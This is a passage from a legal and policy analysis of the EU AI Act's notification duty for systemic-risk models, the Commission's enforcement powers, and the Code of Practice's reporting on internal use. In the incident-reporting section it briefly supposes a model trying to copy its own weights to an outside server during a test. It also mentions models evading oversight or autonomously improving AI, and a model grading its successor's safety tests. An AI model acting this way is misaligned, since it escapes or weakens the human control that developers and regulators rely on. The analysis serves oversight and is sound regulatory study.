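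According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, the April 2025 draft would instead have treated a provider's modified version of its own model as a distinct model if the changes used more than a third of the compute at which the Commission presumed a model to be general-purpose. A third of that compute was about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. Model A's reinforcement learning used 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP, more than 600 times that amount, so it would have created a new model. A company that heavily retrained its models several times a year might have had to notify the Commission each time.

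The European Commission says in its FAQ that it chose the broad notion of a model to give companies legal certainty. Providers constantly make small changes to models already on the market, and sometimes retrain them more thoroughly and sell the result under a new name. The Commission found it hard to say when such changes result in a different model.

The rule is simple for companies to apply, and it has a safety advantage because the provider must assess systemic risk continuously throughout the model's lifecycle and cannot treat an update as a separate, smaller product with no history. The rule also reduces the number of notifications. Suppose the developer of Model B releases it in October, releases improved versions under new names in December and March, and in June trains a version specialised in AI research for its own staff. All four come from the run that started on 1 February, so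 the Commission receives one notification, in January, before any of them exists.

The number of notifications a company sends therefore roughly follows the number of pre-training runs it plans above the threshold. Outsiders cannot check this number against a list of products because, as the Commission acknowledges, determining whether a release is a new model may require non-public details of the training process. A company that launches a product under a new name without notifying the Commission may have broken the rule, or it may have built the product from a model it had already notified.

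Article 52(1) also does not require a provider to update its notification. If later training doubles Model B's compute to 6.0 × 10^25, the figure in the notification remains 3.0 × 10^25. Once the model is on the market, the provider has to keep its technical documentation up to date, but the AI Office receives that documentation only if it asks for it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists computational resources among the documentation's contents.

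Article 52(1) also does not require a provider to report, after the notification, that it has finished training, postponed the release or abandoned the project. If October passes and Model B has not been released, the training run may have failed, or the company may still be testing the model. The company may also have decided that the model is worth more as a tool for its own researchers than as a product. In all these cases the AI Office has only the January filing, and would have to ask the company what happened or learn it from another document.

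### Models in training on 2 August 2025

Chapter V began to apply on 2 August 2025, when several developers were preparing very large models. For a model already in training, the ordinary two weeks would have run out before the duty existed. In the Guidelines, the Commission therefore said it expected notification by 16 August 2025, two weeks after the chapter began to apply, from any provider that had trained, was training or was planning to train a systemic-risk model to place on the market after 2 August.

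For most other duties in that first year, the Commission invited companies that foresaw difficulties to tell the AI Office how and when they would comply. It made no such allowance for notification, which it describes in its FAQ as straightforward and expects from providers "without any further delay". But it could not yet fine a company that missed the deadline.

The broad notion of a lifecycle also widens the exception for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025. These models have until August 2027 to comply, and so do all their later versions. The Commission says the transitional period may still apply to a release "happening now".

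The release date could therefore change the notification deadline by almost two years. Suppose a company finished pre-training a model in the spring of 2025, using 3 × 10^25 FLOP. If it released the first version in the EU on 1 August 2025, it has until August 2027 to notify the Commission of that version and any it has since derived from the same run. If it released the model on 1 September instead, its notification was due by 16 August 2025, even if its staff had been using an identical model all summer. The exception matters less with each new pre-training run, since a model that a company pre-trains and releases after August 2025 gets no extra time.

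### Staff use before release

A company can start using a model internally as soon as training has produced a working version. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a legal analysis by Pistillo (2025) of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gives an early example. GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release in March 2023, according to the risk document OpenAI published with the model.

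GPT-4 predates the AI Act, but Epoch AI estimates that its training compute was about twice the Act's threshold. Under the present rules, OpenAI would have had to estimate this before the large pre-training run and notify the Commission within two weeks. Officials would then have known of the model throughout its six months of internal use. They would have had the compute figure and the method behind it, but the notification would not have had to include the fact that OpenAI's staff had the model or how they used it.

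Early notice of this kind is most reliable for models like GPT-4 and Model B, which are planned from the start to be well above the threshold. By contrast, if engineers at Model A's developer began writing code with it in June, soon after pre-training ended, they had been using it for several weeks by the time the company had to notify the Commission in late July. The company owed no notification during those weeks because the model was still below the threshold.

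In both calendars the company intends to sell the model, and the Commission usually describes the duty with such companies in mind. Its *General FAQ* tells providers to notify the AI Office of systemic-risk models "to be placed on the EU market", and the same words appear in its Q&A on the Code, last updated in July 2026. Elsewhere, the *General FAQ* refers to notification "when developing a model with systemic risk", without mentioning the market. The difference doesn't affect Models A and B, but for a model that the company never intends to release, the wording may determine whether there is a deadline.

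## What the Commission can do with a notification or without one

A provider that has notified the Commission can continue training the model and later release it, because Article 52 contains no approval step or waiting period. The model enters the systemic-risk class when it meets the condition in Article 51(1)(a), whether or not an official has read the notification. The Commission formally decides on the classification only if the provider argues that its model does not belong in the class, or if the Commission itself wants to put a model there.

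### Arguing that a model poses no systemic risk

The European Commission's Guidelines describe two ways for a provider to make a *rebuttal*, the argument under Article 52(2) that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risk. The provider can try to show that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, or accept that the model has them and argue that it still presents no systemic risk.

The first approach works because the Act ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities. The provider must supply the evidence, such as benchmark scores. The Commission then assesses whether the arguments are "manifestly calling into question" the presumption, which suggests that raising some doubt is not enough.

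The Commission also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. Model A from the earlier example is only 7% above it and used about a fiftieth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. Its provider would have a good case for rebuttal if the benchmark scores were equally modest. Many other developers could make a similar argument, now that the largest training runs are so far above the threshold. But rebuttals are meant to be exceptions under the Act, and the Commission has to assess each one and give reasons. If most companies just above the threshold could succeed, raising it would be simpler than assessing their rebuttals one by one.

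Early notification makes a rebuttal harder, because the Commission compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification. Model B's provider files in January, so it would have to compare the capabilities it expects by the end of training with those of the best models in January. By its release in October, the model may be unremarkable. But Article 52(2) mentions arguments only "with its notification" and gives the provider no express way to raise this point later.

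As for the second approach, the Guidelines give no example of a model that has high-impact capabilities but presents no systemic risk. The Commission also does not accept existing or planned safeguards as a reason to take a model out of the class, even if the model refuses to help with weapons or filters block dangerous requests. It reasons that the model still poses systemic risks, which the provider must continuously assess and reduce. If safeguards could take a model out of the class, its provider would no longer have a duty under Article 55 to maintain them.

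### While the Commission decides

Before it rejects a rebuttal, the Commission sends the provider a draft decision and lets it respond. The provider can also see the Commission's file, except for confidential material. These rights come from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Commission must give reasons for its final decision, whether it accepts or rejects the rebuttal. Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act*, a law firm's note for clients, concludes that the Commission still has broad discretion. Article 52 and the Guidelines set no deadline for the decision.

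A slow decision is a problem for the provider because a rebuttal does not suspend its duties. Acceptance ends them only from the day the provider hears of it. Suppose Model A's provider includes a rebuttal in its notification of 24 July and learns on 1 November that the Commission has accepted it. The model crossed the threshold on 4 August, so the provider had to fulfil the duties for systemic-risk models for almost three months, including at the release on 1 October. If the Commission had rejected the rebuttal, the duties would have continued.

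After an acceptance, the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if it becomes known that they will. It must also do so if the decision turns out to rest on information that was substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading. The Commission can then reverse its decision. Model A's provider would have to notify again if, for example, another round of reinforcement learning was going to bring the model close to the most advanced ones.

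As a result, a company must report large changes to a model the Commission has exempted, but Article 52 places no such duty on a company that filed an ordinary notification for a much more capable model.

### When no notification arrives

If the Commission learns of a systemic-risk model that nobody has notified, it may designate the model as having systemic risk under Article 52(1). It has had this power since 2 August 2025, a year before it could impose fines. The Commission says the duties then apply from the moment the model met the condition for systemic risk, even if the designation comes later.

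Suppose Model B's developer never notifies the Commission, which discovers the model in December. The developer's duties began on 2 March, when training passed 10^25 FLOP, so it may have to answer for nine months without proper risk assessments as well as for the missing notification. If it had done the safety work anyway, it would have breached only the duty to notify.

The Commission can designate a model under Article 52(4) without any breach, even if the model is below the threshold. The duties then start when the Commission informs the provider. This later start makes sense because the provider of a model below the threshold had no clear sign that it belonged in the class.

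The Commission bases these decisions on the criteria in Annex XIII, which it can amend through delegated acts. It says in its FAQ that two of them, a model's autonomy and its use of tools, can be decisive. Another criterion, the number of users, can help the Commission designate a popular product, but an unreleased model has no customers. If the Act covers such a model at all, the case for designating it would depend on its size and abilities, which officials would first need to find out about.

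The scientific panel can prompt a designation under Article 52(4) by sending the Commission a *qualified alert*, a formal warning about a model. The European Commission reported that the panel had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began in August 2026. Its members' independence from the companies makes their warnings credible, but also makes them more likely to send an alert about a model they can test or read about than about one a company keeps private.

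A provider whose model the Commission has designated under Article 52(4) can ask for a reassessment after six months. The request must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. The Commission must consider the request but does not have to carry out the reassessment. If it does and keeps the designation, the provider has to wait another six months before asking again. Article 52 does not provide for this reassessment if the provider filed an ordinary notification, or if the Commission designated the model because the provider failed to file.

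### How the Commission would find out

The Commission can designate an unreported model only if it knows the model exists. For released models, public estimates of training compute are an obvious place to start. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), an early set of questions and answers, already relied on Epoch AI for an estimate that training a model at the threshold cost tens of millions of euros.

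Outside estimates of training compute are often wrong by a factor of two, but that hardly matters if a company releases a model at ten times the threshold. The AI Office can check whether it has received a notification and, if not, ask the company for its own count. Such estimates are less useful near the threshold, and outsiders can't make them for models they have never heard of. A Commission official told Tech Policy Press (*Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*) that the AI Office also follows market developments and concerns from national regulators and citizens, but these sources, too, mostly concern products that people can use.

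People can also report breaches to the AI Office through three channels. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains the channel for companies that build on another company's model. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* compares all three.

| Channel | Who can use it | What it covers | Anonymous? |
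|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints channel for downstream providers | Companies that build AI systems on a general-purpose model | Breaches of Articles 53 to 55 by providers with models on the EU market | No |
| AI Act Complaints Tool | Individuals and organisations | AI systems that the AI Office supervises | No |
| AI Act Whistleblower Tool | People with a professional connection to a provider | Breaches of the Act | Yes |

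Neither of the two complaint channels is meant for a missing notification. The one for downstream providers does not cover Article 52, and the general tool is for complaints about systems, while the duty to notify concerns models. A downstream company could still complain that its supplier had failed to assess systemic risk, as Article 55 requires, and the AI Office might discover the missing notification while looking into the complaint. But the company would have to sign the complaint, and PPC Land notes that the supplier can get access to the file. Few companies will want to file a complaint against a supplier they depend on. This route is also unavailable for an unreleased model, because it has no downstream companies.

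The whistleblower tool is therefore the channel best suited to a model that only insiders know about. The AI Office launched it at the end of November 2025 (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). Employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies can use it to write in any official EU language and attach documents. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, a secure inbox lets them answer follow-up questions anonymously.

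An engineer who wanted to report an unnotified model would not need to know whether the company had notified the Commission, because the AI Office can check that itself. The engineer would only need to report that the model exists and roughly how much compute went into it, or how many chips the company used and for how long. Many people on a training team know this. Reports made through the tool could therefore reveal a large secret model even though no outsider could estimate its size.

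The Commission's whistleblower tool still depends on someone taking a personal risk. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) reported that legal protection against retaliation, under the EU's Whistleblower Directive, would start only on 2 August 2026. Anyone who used the tool in its first eight months had to rely mainly on staying anonymous. Many of the engineers who train the largest models work in the United States, where an EU directive is unlikely to help them much against an employer, so anonymity probably still matters more to them. Anonymity offers less protection in a small team, where managers may be able to guess who had access to the documents.

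### The powers in force since August 2026

Once the AI Office knows or suspects that a model exists, it can use four powers that took effect on 2 August 2026.

**Requests for information (Article 91).** The Commission can demand documents and information from a provider. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Officials can use this power to get some of the information that a notification leaves out. For example, they can ask when a company will release a model, or whether its staff already use it, if they can link the question to one of the provider's duties. But they need to know what to ask about, and a notification gives them a specific model to name in a request.

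Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can do this before the model is released. The procedural rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) allow it to demand much more access than a customer has. Officials can ask for the source code, the weights and access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and can ask to inspect and change the system's state while they interact with it. The rules expressly include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider".

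Employee-level access matters for internal use because a company's staff may work with a less restricted version of the model than the public one. Testers who saw only the public version could miss what the internal version can do. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging that would record its access, so that the company cannot study the tests. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider any contracts they had with AI providers in at least the previous 12 months, and the provider can object if it doubts their independence.

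Staff numbers limit how often the Commission can do all this. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is a small team for a class that may already include dozens of models, many with several versions.

Under Article 93, the Commission can order a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. A structured dialogue normally comes first, in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In September 2026, a Commission spokesman publicly mentioned recalls as a possibility "in extreme cases". Cornelißen considered a recall unlikely but no longer unthinkable.

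In urgent cases the Commission can act before it opens formal proceedings. The procedural rules allow interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, if the evidence at first sight points to a breach and there is a risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety.

Restriction, withdrawal and recall all concern a model's availability to others. A company that had to withdraw a model from the EU market could presumably keep using it in its offices in California. To affect that use, the Commission would have to order the company to reduce a particular risk, and the company could dispute whether the Act covers purely internal use.

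**Fines (Article 101).** The maximum is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed amount is the higher one for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could have to pay up to €600 million. Prighter's *Chapter 12 (Art. 99 — 101)*, which reproduces the article, lists the grounds for a fine. The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently:

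- breaches the Act's relevant provisions;
- fails to answer a request for information, or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- fails to carry out a measure ordered under Article 93;
- refuses the Commission access to a model.

Failing to notify is a breach, so the Commission can fine a company for it without showing that the model caused any harm. The Commission can also fine a company for giving a false answer to a request. A company that denies having an unreported model when the AI Office asks therefore risks a second fine, even if it believed it had no duty to report the model.

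Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings. The provider then has at least 21 days to respond, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, according to Mishcon de Reya's copy of Article 101. The procedural rules entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

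The Commission has five years to impose a fine. For continuing conduct, the five years begin when the conduct stops. A failure to notify arguably continues until the company notifies the Commission, in which case a company could not escape a fine by waiting five years. Each request for information or access restarts the period, normally up to a limit of ten years.

The Commission said in the Guidelines that from 2 August 2026 it would enforce the rules against providers that were "not fully compliant on that date". A company that should have notified by 16 August 2025 and still had not done so a year later is therefore at risk of enforcement. A company that notified late, in spring 2026, would probably not be fined for the delay under this wording.

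### The public list

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to ensure that a list of systemic-risk models is published and to keep it up to date, while protecting intellectual property and trade secrets. The article sets no date for the first version.

As of early December 2026, no such list appears to be public. The Commission did not mention one when it announced the start of enforcement in August. Cornelißen reports that in September the Commission declined to say even which versions of the leading companies' models were available in the EU. There is also no public record of any notification under Article 52, any rebuttal or any designation. In mid-October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described incidents at AI companies as the first test of the Commission's powers.

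Some providers may have filed despite the lack of a record. According to Mätzler, the AI Office asked providers of systemic-risk models additional questions about Article 55 in August 2026, so it must have had some way of identifying those companies, though it has not told the public which they were.

Researchers outside the Commission therefore have to decide for themselves which models pose systemic risk. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found that OpenAI had published a summary of the training data for GPT 5.6 Luna but not for GPT 5.6 Sol. The researchers could not tell whether Sol counted as a separate model that needed its own summary, and they judged for themselves that both models carried systemic risks. Counts of such models also differ. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), a consultancy, cited Epoch AI for a total of 12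 notable models above the threshold, but Epoch's own list has 33.

A list would also help companies that modify another company's model without knowing how much compute went into it. The limit at which such a company becomes a provider is 100 times higher if the original is a systemic-risk model, and without a list the company may have to guess which limit applies.

The Commission's own decisions are hard to check too. Outsiders cannot see whether it has accepted rebuttals easily or rejected them all, or how it decides which models are "the most advanced" at a given time. If a company releases a model far above the threshold, a journalist cannot find out from public sources whether the company notified the Commission on time, late or not at all.

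Publishing the list would solve much of this for released models. It might change little for unreleased ones, because of the exception for trade secrets. Model B's developer notifies the Commission in January, nine months before release, and could reasonably object if the Commission revealed the model to competitors by listing it in February. The Commission could meet the objection by adding models only when they reach the market. But then a model that a company kept for its own staff would never appear on the list, even if the company had notified the Commission of it.

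## What the Code of Practice adds to the notification

Article 52 normally requires nothing further from a company once it has notified the Commission of a systemic-risk model. What the AI Office receives next depends largely on whether the company has signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. A signatory must send a document on how it manages risk across its models (the Framework), a report on each systemic-risk model it releases (the Model Report), and reports of serious incidents. Several passages in the Code also concern what a company does with a model internally.

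### What signing means

Thirteen independent experts drew up the Code, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, and the third, on safety and security, is for companies with systemic-risk models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments for these companies, each divided into numbered measures.

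The Commission says in the Guidelines that it will focus on checking whether signatories follow the Code, and that it may count their commitments in their favour when it sets a fine. But following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. The Commission regards the Code as a temporary tool until there are harmonised standards, which are technical standards that would give companies a legal presumption of compliance.

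Because the Code is voluntary, missing one of its deadlines should not by itself breach the Act. But it would give the AI Office a reason to ask how else the company meets its duties under Article 55.

In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed all three chapters. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, along with many smaller companies that probably have no systemic-risk model. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has made the same commitments on systemic risk as the full signatories. The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reported that xAI called other parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation".

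Meta refused to sign the Code. Its executive Joel Kaplan wrote in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the scope of the Act, in a statement reproduced by Mondaq. The leading Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, are not on the list of signatories either. Still, most of the relevant providers have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

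A company that does not sign the Code has to tell the AI Office what measures it has taken and explain how they satisfy the Act. The European Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing its measures with the Code's. It also warns that non-signatories may get more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they work. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that the Code informs how the Commission assesses non-signatories.

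The Code's dates do not apply to companies that have not signed it, such as Meta, and the Guidelines set no date by which these companies would have to describe their risk management.

### The Framework

The Framework is usually the first document to follow the notification. Under Measure 1.1, a signatory must confirm it, which means obtaining the necessary internal approvals, no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission under Article 52(1) and at least two weeks before the model's release. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy within five business days of confirmation.

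If Model B's developer notifies on 24 January, it has to confirm its Framework by 21 February, and the AI Office should have it by about 28 February. The large pre-training run will have been going for four weeks, and the model will be just short of the threshold. Model A's developer notifies on 24 July, so it has to confirm its Framework by 21 August. If it had waited until 10 September to notify, the limit of two weeks before release would have applied instead, and it would have had until 17 September.

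The four weeks start only when the company notifies the Commission. A company that wrongly fails to notify can therefore also delay its Framework until two weeks before release. If such a company never releases the model, neither deadline applies.

A Framework covers the whole company, so a developer that already has one does not need to write another for each model. In that case, the AI Office may learn nothing new about Model B in February. The Framework has to include:

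- the points in a model's development at which the company will run additional tests, and why it chose them;
- the criteria by which it decides whether a risk is acceptable, usually with *tiers*, or levels of risk defined mainly by what a model can do;
- the safeguards it would need at each tier;
- an estimate of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached;
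- whether outsiders, including governments, influence its decisions to proceed, and how;
- who in the company is responsible for managing risk.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) gives companies a detailed checklist for the last item. It distinguishes the people who own a risk, those who monitor it, those who oversee the process and those who provide assurance that the process works.

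A company's estimate of when it will reach its next risk tier could reveal more about unreleased models than any other part of the Framework. A company that expects to reach the next tier for cyber offence in the spring has to say so and give its reasons, though it can give a range or a probability. Samwald and colleagues refer to when the company "will have a model" at that level, not to when it will release one. The company also has to keep the Framework up to date. If an unreleased model reached the tier earlier than estimated, the company would arguably have to send the AI Office a correction. Officials could infer from it that such a model existed, but would not learn what staff were doing with the model.

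Companies must also assess their Frameworks every 12 months after a release, or earlier if they have reason to think a Framework is no longer adequate. The assessment covers how they are developing and using their models and how they expect to do so over the next 12 months. This information would be useful to anyone studying internal use, but Measure 1.4 requires companies to send only the Framework and its updates, not the assessment.

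### The Model Report

The Model Report is far longer than a notification. It must justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and name the conditions under which that justification would fail. It includes all evaluation results that help explain the risks, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and a comparison of the risks with and without safeguards. It also covers the company's protection against theft and any available reports from outside evaluators.

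Under Measure 7.7, the AI Office must have access to the report by the time the company places the model on the market. The company may redact only what national security law requires. It must also complete a full risk assessment before release. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. To allow that much time before a release on 1 October, Model B's developer would have to start testing by about 3 September.

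The company may send the report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers that the company is acting in good faith. For Model B, the extended deadline is 22 October. In the meantime, the company must send an interim report without delay. The interim report needs to contain only the reasons for proceeding (Measure 7.2) and a description of anything about the model that materially changes the wider risk landscape, such as a much more efficient training technique (Measure 7.5).

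The interim report can leave out how the company has used the model (Measure 7.1) and how it plans to develop it further (Measure 7.3). The AI Office may therefore receive the information most relevant to internal use three weeks after the model's public release.

### Updates

Unlike a notification, a Model Report must be updated under Measure 7.6 when the signatory has reasonable grounds to believe that the case for accepting the risks no longer holds. These grounds can include further training, new tools, a change in how people use the model, a serious incident, or an increase in inference compute, which does not count toward the 10^25 threshold.

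If the company deliberately changes the model, it must complete any report update the change requires before putting the changed version on the market. For other changes, it has "a reasonable amount of time" to update the report. The AI Office gets the updated report within five business days of its confirmation.

A company also has to provide an updated report at least every six months for each of its most capable models on the market. It can skip an update if the model's capabilities and behaviour have not changed, if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model is about as safe as one it has already assessed.

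These dates extend Model B's calendar as follows:

| Date | Event | What the AI Office receives |
|---|---|---|
| 24 January | Last day to notify | Compute estimate and method |
| 1 February | Pre-training starts | Nothing |
| 21 February | Last day to confirm the Framework | Framework, by about 28 February |
| 2 March | Training passes 10^25 FLOP | Nothing |
| Early May | Staff start using the model | Nothing |
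| 1 October | Release | Model Report or interim report |
| 22 October | End of the permitted delay | Full Model Report, if the company delayed it |
| 1 April | Six months after release | Updated Model Report, unless an exception applies |

The May date is an assumption based on pre-training ending in late April. The AI Office has no fixed date for receiving information about Model B between the end of February and the start of October. The company's staff use the model for five of those seven months.

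The Model Report must also cover the version of Model B that the developer trains the following June for AI research by its own staff, because Measure 7.1 requires the report to describe the versions a company uses as well as those it sells. But the company does not have to finish updating the report before its researchers start work, because it does not put this version on the market. If the March version led to an updated report in March, the next regular update would be due in September, about three months after the researchers got the June version.

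If Model B is no longer among the developer's most capable models on the market by September, the six-monthly duty would lapse. The AI Office would then hear about the June version only if the company decided that this version undermined the earlier case for accepting the risks, or if officials asked.

### Reports of serious incidents

Signatories also have to report serious incidents, which can happen at any time. Article 55 requires the same of non-signatories, but gives no number of days. The Code sets a limit for the first report according to the type of harm:

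| What the model's involvement led to | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights or their removal by the model itself | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

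The time limit starts when the company knows or reasonably suspects that its model was directly or indirectly involved in the incident. The first report covers what happened, who suffered harm and what the company has done about it. Until the incident is resolved, the company sends an update at least every four weeks. The final report, which includes an analysis of the causes, is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution. The Commission has published a reporting template, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*.

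Samwald and colleagues apply this commitment to the whole lifecycle of a model, so an incident report can reach the AI Office before a Model Report does. Suppose hackers steal Model B's weights on 10 August and the developer finds out on 12 August. Its first report is due by 17 August, more than six weeks before release. Officials would learn from it that the company has a trained model and that the weights were stolen.

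They might learn much less from a near miss. If Model B tried to copy its own weights to an outside server during a test and a safeguard stopped it, the company would have no fixed deadline to report the attempt, though it might have to revise its Framework or add the event to the Model Report later. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out the same gap for models that behave in unintended ways without causing measurable harm. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that an OpenAI incident in July 2026 was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

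### What the Code requires on internal use

The Code's glossary defines "use" of a model as use by the signatory or by others, which includes use by the signatory's own staff. Pistillo nevertheless says the Code refers only indirectly to internal use for AI research, because no measure deals with it separately.

Under Measure 1.2, a signatory must assess risk throughout the model's lifecycle, which for Model B starts on 1 February. Between full assessments, it runs lighter tests at points it chooses, for example when training compute reaches a certain level or more people get access. A developer could make the first day of staff access one of these points, and the AI Office could check this in the Framework, which it receives without having to ask. The company keeps the test results until the Model Report in October, unless officials ask for them under Measure 10.1, which requires signatories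 to keep such records ready. The lighter tests do not have to meet the quality standards for full evaluations.

Measure 4.2 restricts internal use directly. A developer may continue developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If Model B failed the developer's own criteria in May, the developer would have to reduce the risks before letting its researchers use the model. The developer sends the AI Office its reasons for proceeding without being asked, even if its report is only an interim one. The reasons arrive on 1 October, when the researchers have already had the model for five months.

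The developer has a lot of freedom in that decision. It sets the criteria, and because the full assessment is due before release, not before internal use, it can rely on the lighter tests in May. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that access to companies is not enough when the AI Office has to work with definitions that the companies partly control. For instance, the choice of what counts as a conclusive evaluation shapes the result, but companies do not have to disclose it as a choice. GovAI finds that companies have mostly evaluated biological risks using models as they offer them to ordinary customers. An internal version with fewer safeguards or more tools could pose different risks.

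Measure 7.1 has the clearest passage on internal use. It requires the Model Report to describe how the company has used the model and expects to use it, "including its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". If Model B wrote training code for its successor and graded the successor's safety tests, the company should disclose both in the report. Regulators would have good reason to care especially about the grading, because a flaw in Model B could lead the company to overlook the same flaw in the successor.

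The company provides this description without being asked, but not before October. The measure also does not require figures. A company could state that its researchers use Model B for coding and experiments without saying how many copies they run, how much of the research the model does or how closely anyone supervises it. Officials who want those details have to request them.

Measure 7.3 requires the company to describe in general terms how it intends to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models, and how its more advanced models may differ from its current ones. A report on a released model can therefore disclose an unreleased one. If the developer plans to improve Model B with training data from a stronger in-house model, the AI Office should learn of the plan in October without having to ask.

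The 400-billion-parameter model that generated part of Model A's training text should also appear in Model A's report, because the report has to describe the training method and data. The larger model's training compute does not count towards Model A's total. The description only has to be high-level, so it could mention "synthetic data from an internal model" and leave out how capable that model is and what else the company does with it.

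The Code also treats the ability to automate AI research and development as a possible source of systemic risk. Appendix 1.3 lists it alongside self-improvement and the ability to evade human oversight. The list does not itself require companies to send anything to the AI Office, but it affects what they have to consider in their other documents.

Appendix 1.4 makes this harder to ignore. It names four risks that signatories must identify for each model, including loss of control, which may arise when models autonomously create or improve other AI models. Signatories must also define measurable tiers for each risk. A developer should therefore state in its Framework, without being asked, what level of capability it regards as the next step towards loss of control and when it expects to reach that level. Model B's developer would include this in the February document, before any of its staff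 can use the model.

The security rules also cover unreleased models. Companies have to keep a register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights, limit who can access those weights, and isolate models so that they cannot copy themselves out. The Model Report describes these protections, but the register stays inside the company. An official investigating internal use could ask for the register to find out where the copies are.

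### If the model is never released

Suppose Model B's developer decides in September not to release the model because it is worth more as a research tool than as a product. The AI Office has had the notification since January and the Framework since February. It does not receive a Model Report, because the company has to send one only if it places the model on the market. The six-monthly updates also apply only to models on the market, and the Code's post-release access for independent evaluators applies only to models the company has made available. The company could use Model B for years without having to send the description required by Measure 7.1, so the AI Office might know least about the company's most capable model.

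A defender of the Code could reply that the developer has duties even without a report. It has to assess Model B's risks from the start of pre-training, protect the model's weights, and stop using it if the risks become unacceptable. On the European Commission's reading, the Act's own duties on systemic risk begin on 2 March. Officials know of the model from the notification and can ask for the records that Measure 10.1 requires. The Commission also encourages informal cooperation during training and says it expects companies to report proactively.

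This reply is convincing for a model on its way to release, because in the original calendar the developer has real obligations from May to September and the AI Office could check them. It is less convincing about what regulators will know. Neither the informal cooperation nor the proactive reporting has a set date, and a company that has done its safety work badly has the least reason to volunteer the results. Someone in a small office would have to remember a compute estimate from January and ask what became of the model. The Code does not ensure that anyone does this, though a careful official might well do it for the five or six largest developers.

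Even the early duties may not apply to a model that the company never intends to release. Pistillo separates the question of which duties apply before a covered model's release from whether the Act covers a purely internal model at all. If the Act does not cover such a model, the references to the lifecycle cannot change that, and a signatory's commitments would rest on the voluntary Code alone. TNW reads Article 55 more narrowly than the Commission does, with duties that apply only once a model is on the market.

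The answer also affects when the Model Report is due. The European Commission says in its *General FAQ* that placing on the market can include using a model for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. If the researchers' work with Model B counted as such a process, the report would be due in May, when they started using it, even if the company never sold access to the model.

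## Whether the Act covers a model used only inside the company

The AI Act has no article about general-purpose models that a company builds and uses only internally. Whether the Act covers them depends on how broadly one reads "placing on the market", because that phrase determines which models the Act applies to and who counts as a provider. The articles alone suggest that these models are not covered. A recital and the Commission's Guidelines support coverage, but neither is binding. As of early December 2026, no court ruling or Commission decision on the question appears to be public.

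### The articles on their own

Article 2(1)(a) mentions putting into service only for AI systems, not for general-purpose models. The definition of a provider in Article 3(3) makes the same distinction, so the omission is probably deliberate.

Article 3(11) defines putting into service to include supply "for own use". The definition of placing on the market has no such words and depends on Article 3(10), which refers to supply for distribution or use "on the Union market in the course of a commercial activity". A company's lawyers can therefore argue that the drafters knew how to include a developer's own use and chose not to for models.

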